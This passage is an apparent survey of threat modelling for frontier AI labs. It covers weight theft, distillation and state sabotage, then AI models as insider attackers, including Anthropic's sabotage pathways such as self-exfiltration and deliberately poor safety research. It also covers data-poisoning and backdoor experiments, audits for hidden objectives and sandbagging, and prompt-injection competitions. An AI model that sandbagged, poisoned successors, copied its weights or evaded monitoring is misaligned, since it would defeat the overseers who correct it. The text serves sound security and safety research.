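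AI tools can also leak secrets. A coding assistant that can read all of a company's code may include confidential techniques in its suggestions to employees who don't have permission to see them, without anyone breaking through the access controls.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalisation as the main defence, dividing secrets into separate groups so that few people know the whole. In their example, Dr Chen works on training data at an imaginary company and needs to know how a secret training recipe depends on the data. With no compartments, a colleague pastes the entire recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At the highest level of security, Dr Chen does not know who works on the recipe. Two researchers prepare a summary that leaves out the secret parts, a security officer checks it, and staff transfer it on removable media.

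An attacker who took over all of Dr Chen's computers would then get only the summary, and would need a separate operation to get the recipe. This defence does not depend on predicting the attacker's methods, so it should remain useful against more capable attackers. However, it is expensive, and the top level may involve on-site living quarters, travel restrictions and a ban on remote work. The separation would also protect much less if the company gave one AI system access to every compartment.

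### The SL5 draft standard

In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues turned RAND's top security level into a draft standard with detailed requirements, including the bandwidth cap. They work for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants leading AI laboratories to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. About 100 engineers and security specialists contribute to the task force's technical work. This first version of the standard covers measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new kinds of chip.

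The draft is not an independent check on RAND's conclusions. It adopts RAND's definition of an OC5 attacker almost unchanged. Its acknowledgements include Jason Clinton of Anthropic, Vijay Bolina, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Phil Venables, formerly of Google Cloud, all of whom RAND had thanked in 2024. The two RAND reports also share a co-author, Sella Nevo. Using the same experts is reasonable when few people know the subject, but the three documents may have the same gaps as a result.

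Thiergart and colleagues mainly consider a laboratory close to fully automating AI research. They expect a model that can do this to be worth more to the company for its internal research than for what customers would pay to use it. The assets include the model and any research or software that would help a rival build something similar. The data that goes into the model is also an asset, because an attacker could use it to plant a backdoor, and so are the model's answers, because a rival could learn from them.

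The draft standard sets the goals of confidentiality, integrity and availability for these assets, which are familiar from the STRIDE checklist. Theft of the weights breaches confidentiality, a backdoor compromises integrity and the destruction of a data centre reduces availability. The standard covers a wider range of attacks, at least in principle, than the two RAND reports, which concentrate on confidentiality.

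Its defences fall into five streams:

- Network security cuts the laboratory's most sensitive network off from the outside world and keeps the weights in smaller, more restricted enclaves within it.
- Physical security houses the equipment in shielded rooms, based on American government standards for secret material.
- Machine security requires AI chips that protect a model even if an attacker controls the computer around them.
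- Personnel security vets and monitors staff according to what they can reach, and requires two people to approve critical operations.
- Supply chain security checks hardware, suppliers and any data that comes in from outside.

Incoming data is the most difficult of these. Even on an air-gapped network, researchers need to bring in text, code and images, any of which could poison a model in training or manipulate it in use. The draft requires staff to hold all outside data in a separate area until it passes an automated screening, and to review suspicious items themselves. But Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to detect hostile content reliably, and that the best current methods are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. The bandwidth cap does not help, because it limits only what leaves the enclave. A determined attacker could therefore still reach the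 model surface even if the other four streams worked perfectly.

Two other gaps may matter more as attackers become more capable. Current AI chips have no way to stop an attacker from combining several permitted operations into one that leaks data. The task force is also unsure whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help. The draft mentions misaligned AI as a distinct form of insider threat but leaves specific defences to later versions.

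### Rivals who steal and rivals who sabotage

In a joint advisory, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and three other Chinese companies of theft by distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. This requires neither stealing weights nor breaking into systems. According to the advisory, the companies have collected billions of tokens of text from American models since at least late 2024. They made millions of requests, partly through intermediaries that hid who was asking.

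NSA, CISA and FBI say this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying the government ordered it. The agencies also belong to a government that is competing with China over AI. Their advisory is good evidence that distillation belongs in a threat model, but it does not show what an OC5 operation would look like. RAND included distillation in its 2024 list. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have no separate entry for it, although their levels assume that a company has already protected its weights. The SL5 standard avoids the problem by keeping the protected network away from the public, which does not help a company that wants to sell access to the same model.

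Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2025 American indictment of a former employee of a large technology company, accused of stealing secrets. Prosecutors allege that the employee, a Chinese national, uploaded confidential technical information and left to start another company. The alleged theft followed the route that the experts considered open to attackers of every grade.

A rival that cannot steal a system may try to disable it instead. Thiergart and colleagues say that states have strong incentives to acquire automated AI research or to stop their rivals from acquiring it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang build a theory of deterrence on the second incentive. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction,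 after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state has reason to fear a rival's superintelligence project whether it succeeds or fails. If the rival controls the AI, it may be able to dominate everyone else, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. They therefore expect other states to threaten to sabotage the project, through methods ranging from covert cyberattacks that degrade a training run to physical strikes on data centres. They believe that sabotage is relatively easy and that the leading AI powers are already in this stand-off. They compare it to the early 1960s, when the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

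The argument is better evidence that a state would have a motive to attack than that it would do so. The United States did not attack the Chinese programme, and a state might hold back because it fears retaliation or cannot tell how close its rival is. But a threat model has to cover attackers who are usually, but not always, deterred. Sabotage also requires less than theft, since damaging a power supply may be enough, whereas a thief has to get the weights out intact.

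This changes which defences are useful. A bandwidth cap and strong encryption may stop a thief, but they don't help a building that has lost power. RAND's SL5 also puts security ahead of availability. For instance, engineers may not connect an outside device to the isolated network during an urgent failure. This is sensible against theft, but it might help a saboteur who wants the system to stay offline. Thiergart and colleagues let each laboratory decide which physical requirements apply, depending on whether it is mainly worried about theft or also about sabotage. None of the key measures they list for the five streams deals with recovery after an attack.

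The two approaches also disagree about secrecy. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to have some view into each other's data centres, and want the centres to be far from cities, to make the stand-off more stable. An ordinary threat modeller would count anything a rival can see as an exposure. Both positions are reasonable, because visibility can give a rival less reason to attack by confirming that a project is harmless, but can also show it where an attack would do the most damage.

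### Above the top grade

OC5 is the top of RAND's scale because no human institution can do better. The scale measures effort in people, time and money. AI changes how much of each an operation needs, so the grades could become out of date even if the categories of attack stay the same. An OC4 operation takes 100 people about a year. If 100 AI agents were as skilled as those people and kept up the elevenfold overall speed advantage reported in *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence*, they would finish in about 33 days. Nevo expects AI to strengthen attackers with fewer resources too, so a small group with an OC2 budget might soon be able to do what once took an OC3 team.

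RAND also assumes that each grade can do everything the grades below it can. This is roughly true of human organisations, because a state that can afford 1,000 specialists can also hire a burglar. But a superintelligence might find software flaws that no OC5 team could find and still be unable to physically enter a building. It would have no soldiers, legal cover or decades-old network of agents unless it acquired them from people. Calling it "OC6" would overstate some of its abilities and hide its dependence on people for others.

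Another limitation of the scores is that RAND rated each vector separately. RAND says that attackers' ability to combine vectors creatively was beyond the scope of its analysis, although the experts considered it informally when they helped to set the security levels. A superintelligence would presumably be especially good at combining vectors, so a low score for each step would be poor evidence that an entire attack was unlikely.

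Rating a superintelligent AI separately in each of the nine categories would make more sense. For running unauthorised code, a cautious modeller would assume that it surpasses OC5. For physical access, its rating would depend on which people and machines it could control, so persuading one human operator, such as a guard, could raise that rating more than any improvement in hacking.

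## Documents that treat the AI itself as the attacker

RAND's catalogues cover attacks by people who want something an AI company has. A newer group of documents considers attacks by the company's own AI, which may already have the passwords, the source code and the staff's trust. A panel of security experts contributed to one, AI developers have written several about their own models, and Microsoft's chief executive published another in October 2026.

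### What a panel of experts thought it was worth

Gekker and colleagues wanted to know which projects would most improve AI security. They invited 30 experts to interviews, of whom five took part, and compiled a preliminary list of 60 projects. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society then met at a workshop, added their own ideas and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven more experts estimated how much effort each project would take, and the researchers counted how many serious efforts already existed.

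The final list had 68 projects. One of them was threat modelling for an AI that attacks the infrastructure hosting it, which Gekker and colleagues rank fifth for cost-effectiveness. They calculated cost-effectiveness as:

average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The added 1 stands for the new project, and the formula assumes that everyone working on a problem shares the credit equally. Threat modelling's score of 0.65 implies a denominator of about 45, compared with about 260 for the project with the highest importance score, a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI. Threat modelling therefore did well because the experts considered it fairly easy, because few people were doing it yet, or both.

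It missed the top ten for importance, with an average of 29.13 against 35.20 for tenth place. This gap means less than it seems to. Before averaging, the team converted the ratings of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a single 5 counted for as much as ten 4s. Only one set of ratings from 14 people or fewer produces an average of 29.13. Eight people must have rated the project, with two choosing 5, three choosing 4 and three choosing 3:

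(2 × 100 + 3 × 10 + 3 × 1) ÷ 8 = 29.125

If one of the people who chose 3 had chosen 5, the average would have been 41.5, and the project would have come fifth for importance as well as cost-effectiveness. On the raw scores it came sixth for cost-effectiveness, but the published list leaves out a higher-scoring project on auditing, which appears only in the list for importance. A panel this small can show that specialists take the problem seriously, but its rankings change too easily to settle how a company should divide its budget.

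Three authors are from the red-teaming company Irregular, whose researchers also helped to design the interviews and the workshop. Another author, Everett Smith, co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents. RAND gave its independent reviewers the full list of commercial interests and asked them whether the method favoured anyone. The interests probably matter more for which projects were listed than for the votes, since the researchers compiled the first 60 projects themselves.

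### Means of access and goal of attack

The project mainly concerns an AI that attacks at the direction of another party, such as a member of staff, a criminal group, a state or another AI system. Gekker and colleagues add that the vast majority of the work would also help against an AI that attacked on its own initiative. This is convincing for barriers, because a limit on what an agent can reach works whoever is behind it, but less convincing for detection. An outsider who controls a program inside a company usually has to send it instructions, which defenders can look for, but a capable agent might not need instructions.

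Gekker and colleagues do not supply a catalogue of such attacks, but they propose that someone should write one and sort it along two axes:

- **Means of access.** Their examples are using a developer's credentials, persuading people to grant access, and exploiting a technical flaw directly.
- **Goal of the attack.** Their examples are taking data out, gaining extra privileges and denying service to others.

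RAND's nine categories mostly describe means of attack. The second axis, the attacker's goal, is useful because some defences block a goal whatever the means. A bandwidth cap slows the removal of a model's weights whether the AI stole a password, deceived an engineer or found a flaw in the software. Training staff to resist deception, by contrast, hinders one means of access whatever the goal. Defences that block goals are worth more against a superintelligence because nobody can list every means it might use.

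The three example goals match three of the six STRIDE categories: information disclosure, elevation of privilege and denial of service. They leave out tampering, which AI developers seem to worry about most in their own models.

### What developers fear from their own models

The sabotage section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) defines sabotage as an AI with powerful access inside an organisation acting on its own to exploit, manipulate or tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The report focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model, which staff used heavily for coding and generating data. It considers eight pathways in four groups.

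| Category | Anthropic's pathways | Main attack surface |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotaging research | Doing poor work across safety research on purpose; sabotaging particular safety projects; sabotaging research at other AI developers | Model and people |
| Tampering with successor models | Hiding flaws in code for future misaligned models to use; poisoning the training data of future models | Model and infrastructure |
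| Escaping control | Copying its own weights and operating independently; running inside the company without authorisation | Infrastructure |
| Skewing decisions | Sabotaging decisions within major governments | People |

Only one of the eight pathways involves stealing weights, whereas all 38 attack vectors in RAND's 2024 catalogue do. A laboratory could meet RAND's highest security level and still have little protection against an AI that deliberately did poor safety research. Most of the pathways require no break-in. The AI would be doing the job staff gave it, but badly or with an extra aim.

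An AI that generates training data might tamper with its successor by shaping something like the next model's character. This has no close human equivalent, because a disgruntled engineer can damage a project but cannot shape the character of whoever the company hires next.

Anthropic says it would consider serious harm from sabotage very unlikely if AI models could not reliably carry out complex technical work and people reviewed everything they did. If models routinely did major technical work with very little oversight, as senior employees do, it would consider such harm "highly plausible", depending on the models' goals and how closely people monitored them. The same model could therefore become more dangerous if staff grew used to trusting it and oversaw it less.

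This definition of sabotage excludes misuse by staff, because the AI has to be acting on its own. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) covers both problems in one framework. It has two sources of danger, an AI that misbehaves and a person with inside access, and three outcomes: sabotage of AI research, direct catastrophic misuse and theft of the weights. Either source can lead to any of the outcomes. An employee might use an internal model to develop a biological weapon, or help an outside group steal the model.

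Staff often have access to more dangerous systems than the public does. Delaney and colleagues point out that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it, and that some internal versions of models lack the usual safety filters. Contractors had 133 million exchanges with Anthropic's models over eleven months with the bioweapon filters off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which cites the August 2026 edition of Anthropic's risk report. The figure measures exposure and doesn't show that anyone misused the models.

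Delaney and colleagues suggest assessing both the AI and the staff by means, motive and opportunity, all of which they consider necessary for harm. Tests of an AI's abilities provide evidence about its means. "Honeypot" tests, which offer the model a tempting chance to misbehave, provide some of the evidence about its motive. Its permissions and the monitoring around it provide evidence about its opportunity. A superintelligence would have the means by definition and might recognise a honeypot, so opportunity is the factor its developer could still measure and control.

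Other developers use overlapping categories. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that OpenAI divides the dangers of autonomous AI into four: acting independently over long periods, underperforming on purpose, replicating itself and undermining safeguards. Google DeepMind tracks "instrumental reasoning", roughly a model's ability to work out what would help it towards a goal. Anthropic's list describes events inside an organisation, while OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's categories mostly describe a model's abilities or behaviours. A security team can use the events more directly, because each one identifies a system or decision to protect.

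METR has also assessed companies instead of single models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the dangers from misaligned AI agents working inside each company.

### Why Anthropic calls the risk low

Anthropic published a pilot version of its sabotage report in 2025, covering Claude Opus 4. METR (2025) counted nine pathways in it, one more than in 2026, and agreed that the risk was low. Anthropic (2025) relied partly on the limits of the model's abilities, which it considered strong reassurance against any plan that needed long, reliable work and evasion of detection, but weaker against harm from a single action.

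In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from sabotage "very low but not negligible". It supported this with four claims:

1. Experience with earlier models and with the training process gave little reason to expect dangerous goals.
2. Tests of Opus 4.6 found no dangerous goals that it pursued consistently.
3. The model was not capable of undermining those tests.
4. The model had limited ability to reason without showing it, and limited ability to complete long tasks.

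The third and fourth claims are about what the model could not do, and the second depends on the third. None of these three would hold for a superintelligence. The list of pathways could still be useful for a much more capable model, but the rating would not apply to it.

In its assessment of Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low", because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. The eight pathways stayed essentially the same between February and August, so the change came from events rather than from a new idea about how an AI might attack. The August report also covers a more capable model, known only as Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company uses it heavily in-house for coding, agentic work and generating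 data.

The most detailed criticism of the August report is *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Anthropic argues in the August report that its threat modelling is sufficient, meaning that pathways outside its list add little risk. Mowshowitz calls the list useful but denies that it can represent the dangers left off it. If a team thinks of eight dangers and then works out why each is under control, that is little evidence about a ninth that it never considered. The eight would be representative only if the team had built its defences first and checked them against the list afterwards, as researchers test a model on data kept out of its training.

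This is a strong objection, and it follows from the theory of more capable attackers, because a list of attacks is a forecast of the attacker's moves. Anthropic can partly answer it, because some of its arguments do not depend on the list. A developer has a fair chance of noticing even an unexpected attack if the model cannot hide what it is doing. But Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if the model had strong hidden abilities. Mowshowitz also doubts that the company would notice an attack, because three intrusions into real systems happened during its tests, and it found them only when it searched its past records.

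Mowshowitz also objects to the scope of Anthropic's definition of sabotage. In February, it included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. By August, he says, it excluded them, along with careless code. He thinks much of the real danger lies in incidental harm, where an AI damages something while doing its task. Anthropic's narrower definition is easier to reason about, but an infrastructure team has to plan for both deliberate and incidental harm, because an AI can corrupt a training run without intending to.

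### The model as an insider

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argues in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026) that organisations should treat every advanced model as an insider risk. He applies the term "Super Intelligence" to systems that companies already use, which are far less capable than the term usually implies. His argument does not assume that models are malicious, since any capable person with access to important systems can also make mistakes or come under someone else's control. Organisations have decades of experience with human insiders. They limit the damage by verifying each person's identity, restricting their access and keeping records.

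Nadella mainly recommends keeping the controls outside the model. He takes this from a 1970s security principle that a program must not be able to bypass or alter the mechanism that enforces its permissions. He also wants tamper-proof records of every meaningful action, and a way for an authorised person to stop a model mid-task. Microsoft sells software for managing identities and permissions, so the approach would suit its business. It is still good advice, and following it does not require settling whether a particular model is misaligned.

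The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also covers this threat. Delaney and colleagues quote its signatories' commitment to protect against insider threats, including theft or sabotage "carried out by models". The draft SL5 standard, however, still has no specific defences against this kind of insider.

Some of the best protections against human insiders depend on facts about humans. For example, the rule that two people must approve a sensitive action works because two people seldom make the same mistake or want the same wrong thing. Gekker and colleagues warn that two AI agents trained on similar data are likely to share blind spots, and the same deceptive input may fool both. Replacing two human approvers with two agents could therefore remove most of the rule's value, even if the rule is still formally followed.

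Nadella recommends using different models to check one another, which should help if the models really are different. But he acknowledges that an opaque model watched by another opaque model is a set of "nested black boxes". Gekker and colleagues prefer human review, limits enforced by hardware, or formal proofs. However, reviewing thousands of agent requests is tiring, and a tired reviewer may approve them without reading them.

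Vetting and punishment also carry over poorly to AI. An employer can check a candidate's history, finances and references, but a new model has only its training and test results to check. Many dishonest employees hold back because they fear losing their job or going to prison, but nobody knows whether any threat would deter an AI. Companies investigate suspicious employees by hand, one at a time, so a large number of agents could overwhelm the investigators. An attacker who gains influence over one agent may also be able to extend that influence to the agents working with it.

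In other respects, an AI is easier to guard than a person. Gekker and colleagues recommend giving each agent a temporary identity with only the permissions its current task requires. Few employees would tolerate having their access changed so often. Monitoring an agent also raises fewer privacy concerns than monitoring staff, so a company can record far more of what the agent does.

The insider comparison is therefore most useful for deciding what an AI should be allowed to access and least useful for deciding whether to trust it. This suits a threat model for superintelligence, because a more capable system could manipulate judgments about trust most easily.

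### How much to publish

Developers publish little of their threat models in their general safety policies. Stelling and colleagues scored the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Only Meta and xAI published concrete scenarios or chains of events leading to harm. No company rated the probability or severity of its scenarios, and none scored above 10% for having a way to find dangers it had not already thought of.

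The policies were especially thin on cases where the AI itself is the attacker. Meta's example scenario is an automated attack on a well-defended corporate network, and xAI's is the design of a biological or chemical weapon in five steps. Both involve people misusing a model. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%. Google DeepMind described its own thresholds for misalignment as "exploratory and intended for illustration only".

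These scores need careful reading because Stelling and colleagues assessed only the policies, not system cards or risk reports, and checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Their organisation, SaferAI, had also helped to write the policy of G42, which came third. They used Anthropic's policy from May 2025, and Anthropic's later reports disclose much more. According to METR (2026), Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 names the factors that reduce the risk in each pathway and estimates how strong each one is.

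Publication lets outsiders find mistakes. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the section did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. Anthropic also corrected its own account of Claude Mythos Preview within three days of the date on its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). It clarified, among other things, that testers had attacked only one key component of its monitoring system, which makes a large difference to anyone relying on the monitoring. Readers can also compare editions and see that Anthropic stopped counting innocent mistakes.

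There are good reasons to withhold some details. Anthropic redacted some parts of its 2025 pilot because they could help people misuse its models, and others because they were commercially sensitive. Delaney and colleagues add that a description of a company's defences against insiders could guide a malicious insider. They recommend sending that description to regulators in a confidential annex and publishing a summary of the dangers from the AI itself.

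This division makes sense when the insider is a person, but it is less clear why the part about the AI should be safer to publish. Public documents can end up in the training data of later models, so a detailed account of how a company monitors its AI may eventually reach the AI. Keeping the document private may not prevent this. Mowshowitz mentions that Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of the report, so a model from the family being assessed had read the case for trusting it. A company that wants to hide its monitoring methods from its models has to restrict what they can read internally as well as what it publishes.

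The case for publishing the categories, evidence and reasoning is strong. An attacker learns almost nothing about how to succeed from a list like Anthropic's eight pathways, but other developers can use it to check their own defences, and critics can point out what is missing. Secrecy is easiest to justify for the exact workings of monitoring, such as what triggers an alert. Independent reviewers can read those parts in confidence, as METR did with the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, and tell the public whether they support the conclusion. According to Mowshowitz, the trust that helps to govern Anthropic could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so.

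Keeping the details of monitoring secret would give limited protection against a superintelligence, which might work out how the monitoring operates without reading about it. Developers can still use secrecy to gain time, but a defence that would fail once the AI understood it should not be the only one protecting the weights or training data.

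## Experiments on attacks against the model

Expert lists and risk reports mostly describe attacks that people expect. Researchers also have experimental evidence about attacks on models, because they can build a model, attack it and count how often the attack works. These attacks differ in when they happen and what they put at risk.

| When | Attack | What the attacker does | What it puts at risk |
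|---|---|---|---|
| In training | Data poisoning and backdoors | Gets corrupted examples into the training data | The model's own behaviour, wherever people use it |
| In use | Hostile inputs, such as prompt injection | Writes something that the finished model will read | Data, money and systems that the model can reach |
| In use | Extraction | Collects the model's answers and trains another model on them | The developer's investment, and its control over who has the model's abilities |

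### Poisoning during training

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the training data. Researchers used to measure poisoning by the share an attacker controls. Larger models train on more data, so a fixed share means more poisoned documents, and poisoning seemed likely to become less practical as models grew. Most of the team behind the paper came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

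They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (individual weights), and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. The documents taught the models a backdoor that was easy to measure, which was to write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. With 250 documents the backdoor worked at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 it did not work. For the largest models, 250 documents were a tiny fraction of the training tokens, which are words or parts of words:

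420,000 poisoned tokens ÷ 260 billion tokens in total ≈ 0.00016%

Earlier research had assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the data. For a 13-billion-parameter model, that would mean about 155,000 documents of the same length.

The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the later stage of training that adapts an existing model. The backdoor in these experiments made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether there were 1,000 clean examples or 100,000.

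The study has several limits. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, and leading models are far larger. The backdoors were simple, and more complicated behaviour might need more documents. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted early would survive the safety training that developers carry out before release, and in one experiment further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. The results are strong evidence that size alone does not protect a model, but they do not show that an outsider could get a working backdoor into a commercial product.

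At least one outsider has reportedly done something similar. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, working alone, put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text later let users get around the model's safety rules.

Filtering the training data makes an outsider's task harder. If a filter removed 99.9% of poisoned documents, an attacker who needed 250 to get through would have to plant 250,000. Banerjee and Aarne make a similar calculation and draw a pessimistic conclusion, because the planted text would still be only about 0.0003% of a very large model's training data. But if the number of documents matters more than their share, filtering is a real obstacle, because planting 250,000 documents unnoticed is a much bigger operation than planting 250.

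This reassurance depends on poisoned documents looking suspicious, and newer research suggests that they don't have to. Banerjee and Aarne describe the paper *Phantom Transfer*, in which an AI judge failed to pick out the poisoned examples even after the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. In another paper, a model learned both a trigger and a harmful behaviour by generalising from data that contained neither, so a filter that searches for harmful content would find nothing in that data.

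### From sabotage to secret loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne arrange attacks on a model's integrity along a spectrum. Sabotage, which makes the model worse at its job, is at one end, and subversion, which makes the model serve the attacker, covers the rest.

| Type | What the model does | How hard it is to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | Performs badly or wastes computing power | Fairly easy, because test scores drop |
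| Ideological bias | Favours one political side everywhere | Fairly easy, by asking many political questions |
| Basic backdoor | Misbehaves when a trigger appears | Hard, because tests may never include the trigger |
| Sophisticated secret loyalty | Works for someone's interests on its own initiative, without a trigger | Hardest, because the model may hide its aims from evaluators |

A basic backdoor and a secret loyalty could come from the same kind of poisoned data. According to Banerjee and Aarne, the main difference is how capable the model is. They think current models cannot yet scheme on an attacker's behalf, but that poisoned data which produces a simple bias today might produce a scheming agent in a more advanced system. If they are right, experiments on small models can show how much poisoned data an attack needs but will badly underestimate the damage the attack could do in a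 superintelligence.

Anyone can try to poison the data used in a model's early training, because much of it comes from the public web. But an outsider cannot control which documents the developer selects or how the model responds to them, and Banerjee and Aarne doubt that such an indirect method could create a sophisticated loyalty. The data for later training is mostly private, so poisoning it usually requires inside access, although feedback from ordinary users is a partial exception. Replacing the finished weights with a poisoned copy also requires inside access, but a developer can detect the swap by comparing the file's digital fingerprint with the original's.

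The subtlest attacks are mainly open to employees, to states that recruit employees or break into the company's network, and to executives who can override its security controls. A misaligned AI that helps to train its successor could also carry them out. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers and expect terrorist groups to manage only crude poisoning of public data. These rankings are the authors' judgement, because there are too few known cases to test them.

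### Auditing models for planted secrets

A developer that cannot rule out poisoning needs a way to find its effects in the finished model. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested this by planting a hidden objective in a model and asking four teams to find it. They created the objective by training the model with a flawed scoring system that it could exploit (*Spilling the Beans*, 2025). They also trained it to conceal what it had learned. The teams used prompting and interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings (*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, 2026). Three of the four teams succeeded (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

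In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which means concealing an ability during a test. One team prepared five models. Two performed below their real ability unless a password appeared, and the other three were harmless decoys with odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to work out which were which. It classified one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly accusing all three decoys. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, still fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from coin tosses.

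The decoys probably explain much of the difference. The 2025 game with the hidden objective had none, so a team lost nothing by being too suspicious. A real auditor would face the same problem as Taylor and colleagues' team, because ordinary models have many harmless oddities.

Taylor and colleagues found that training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance every time. This training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it removed sandbagging more reliably than it detected it. It may also work less well on a model that underperforms as part of a plan, because the researchers had only trained theirs to do badly without the password. The experiment used one team of auditors and one underlying model for both sandbaggers, so the scores are weak evidence of how often auditors would fail in general.

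Sheshadri and colleagues scaled the idea up by replacing the human auditors with an AI agent. They made 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B by combining 14 hidden behaviours with four training methods, and trained each version not to reveal its behaviour when asked. The agent questioned each version and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

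The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts when it used ordinary conversation. The best tool, which used another AI to generate many varied prompts, raised this to 58%. But the results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target. The agent's average success rate across tools was 51% on the easiest group of models and 22% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows which group a model with a real hidden objective would resemble.

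In *AuditBench*, tools that look inside the model did worse overall than the best prompting tools. But Banerjee and Aarne argue that testing a model only from outside is inadequate, and that internal methods can often find backdoors it misses. Both could be right, because several of the behaviours in *AuditBench*, such as flattering the user, appear in normal conversation, so an auditor can find them by talking to the model. An outside tester has much less evidence of a backdoor whose trigger is unknown. Even the benchmark's "secret loyalty" is a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, which would count as ideological bias on Banerjee and Aarne's spectrum.

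These results don't show whether people could audit a superintelligence. The AI auditor, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, was newer than the Llama model it examined and probably more capable. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also finds that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use.

### Hostile inputs to a finished model

An attacker who cannot alter the training data can still attack the finished model through the text it reads. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of hostile input. In a direct prompt injection, a user tries to override the developer's instructions. In an indirect prompt injection, the hostile instructions are in material that an AI agent reads while working, such as an email or a web page. In a jailbreak, an attacker tries to get help that developers have trained the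 model to refuse.

Indirect injection matters most for a threat model because the attacker can use the agent's access without an account, a password or any contact with the user.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts at indirect prompt injection against 13 leading models. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3%. The 41 scenarios covered coding, operating a computer and using tools such as email. An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent took a specific harmful action and its reply to the user showed no sign of it.

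Attacks succeeded against every model tested, at rates from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even the lowest rate means about one success in every 200 attempts, which is little protection against an attacker who can automate them. More capable models were not reliably harder to fool, so developers cannot assume that intelligence alone would make a superintelligence resist manipulation.

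The attackers could see the conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that a real attacker often would not have. But they had only one turn and could not adapt to the agent's response within it. The organisers switched off extended reasoning in most of the models, which may have changed the results. Staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta helped to write the paper, which ranks their own companies' models, but the participants did not know which model they were attacking.

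AI can now also do this kind of testing. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to find prompt injections by repeatedly attacking other models while those models learned to resist. In scenarios from the 2025 round of the competition, it found substantially more successful attacks than the human participants had. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss. GPT-Red also worked against a real system, an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. Given a description of the machine and a simulation to practise on, it achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

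OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, its latest model at the time. GPT-Red then succeeded in under 4% of attempts against it, and none of the human attacks from the 2025 competition still worked. This is real progress, but the result on the human attacks is less informative because those attacks were already known within the companies, and a new attacker would not be limited to them. On sets of GPT-Red's strongest attacks and unfamiliar scenarios that OpenAI had kept out of training, GPT-5.6's average rate of resisting attacks ranged from just over 50% to 89%.

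Dziemian and colleagues point out that earlier defences reported to have stopped every attack failed easily once attackers adapted to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) covers the same problem. Partly for this reason, the competition is now repeated with new scenarios and newer models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026, as well as a three-week public contest with large prizes for attacks on agents in commercial use.

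### Copying a model through its answers

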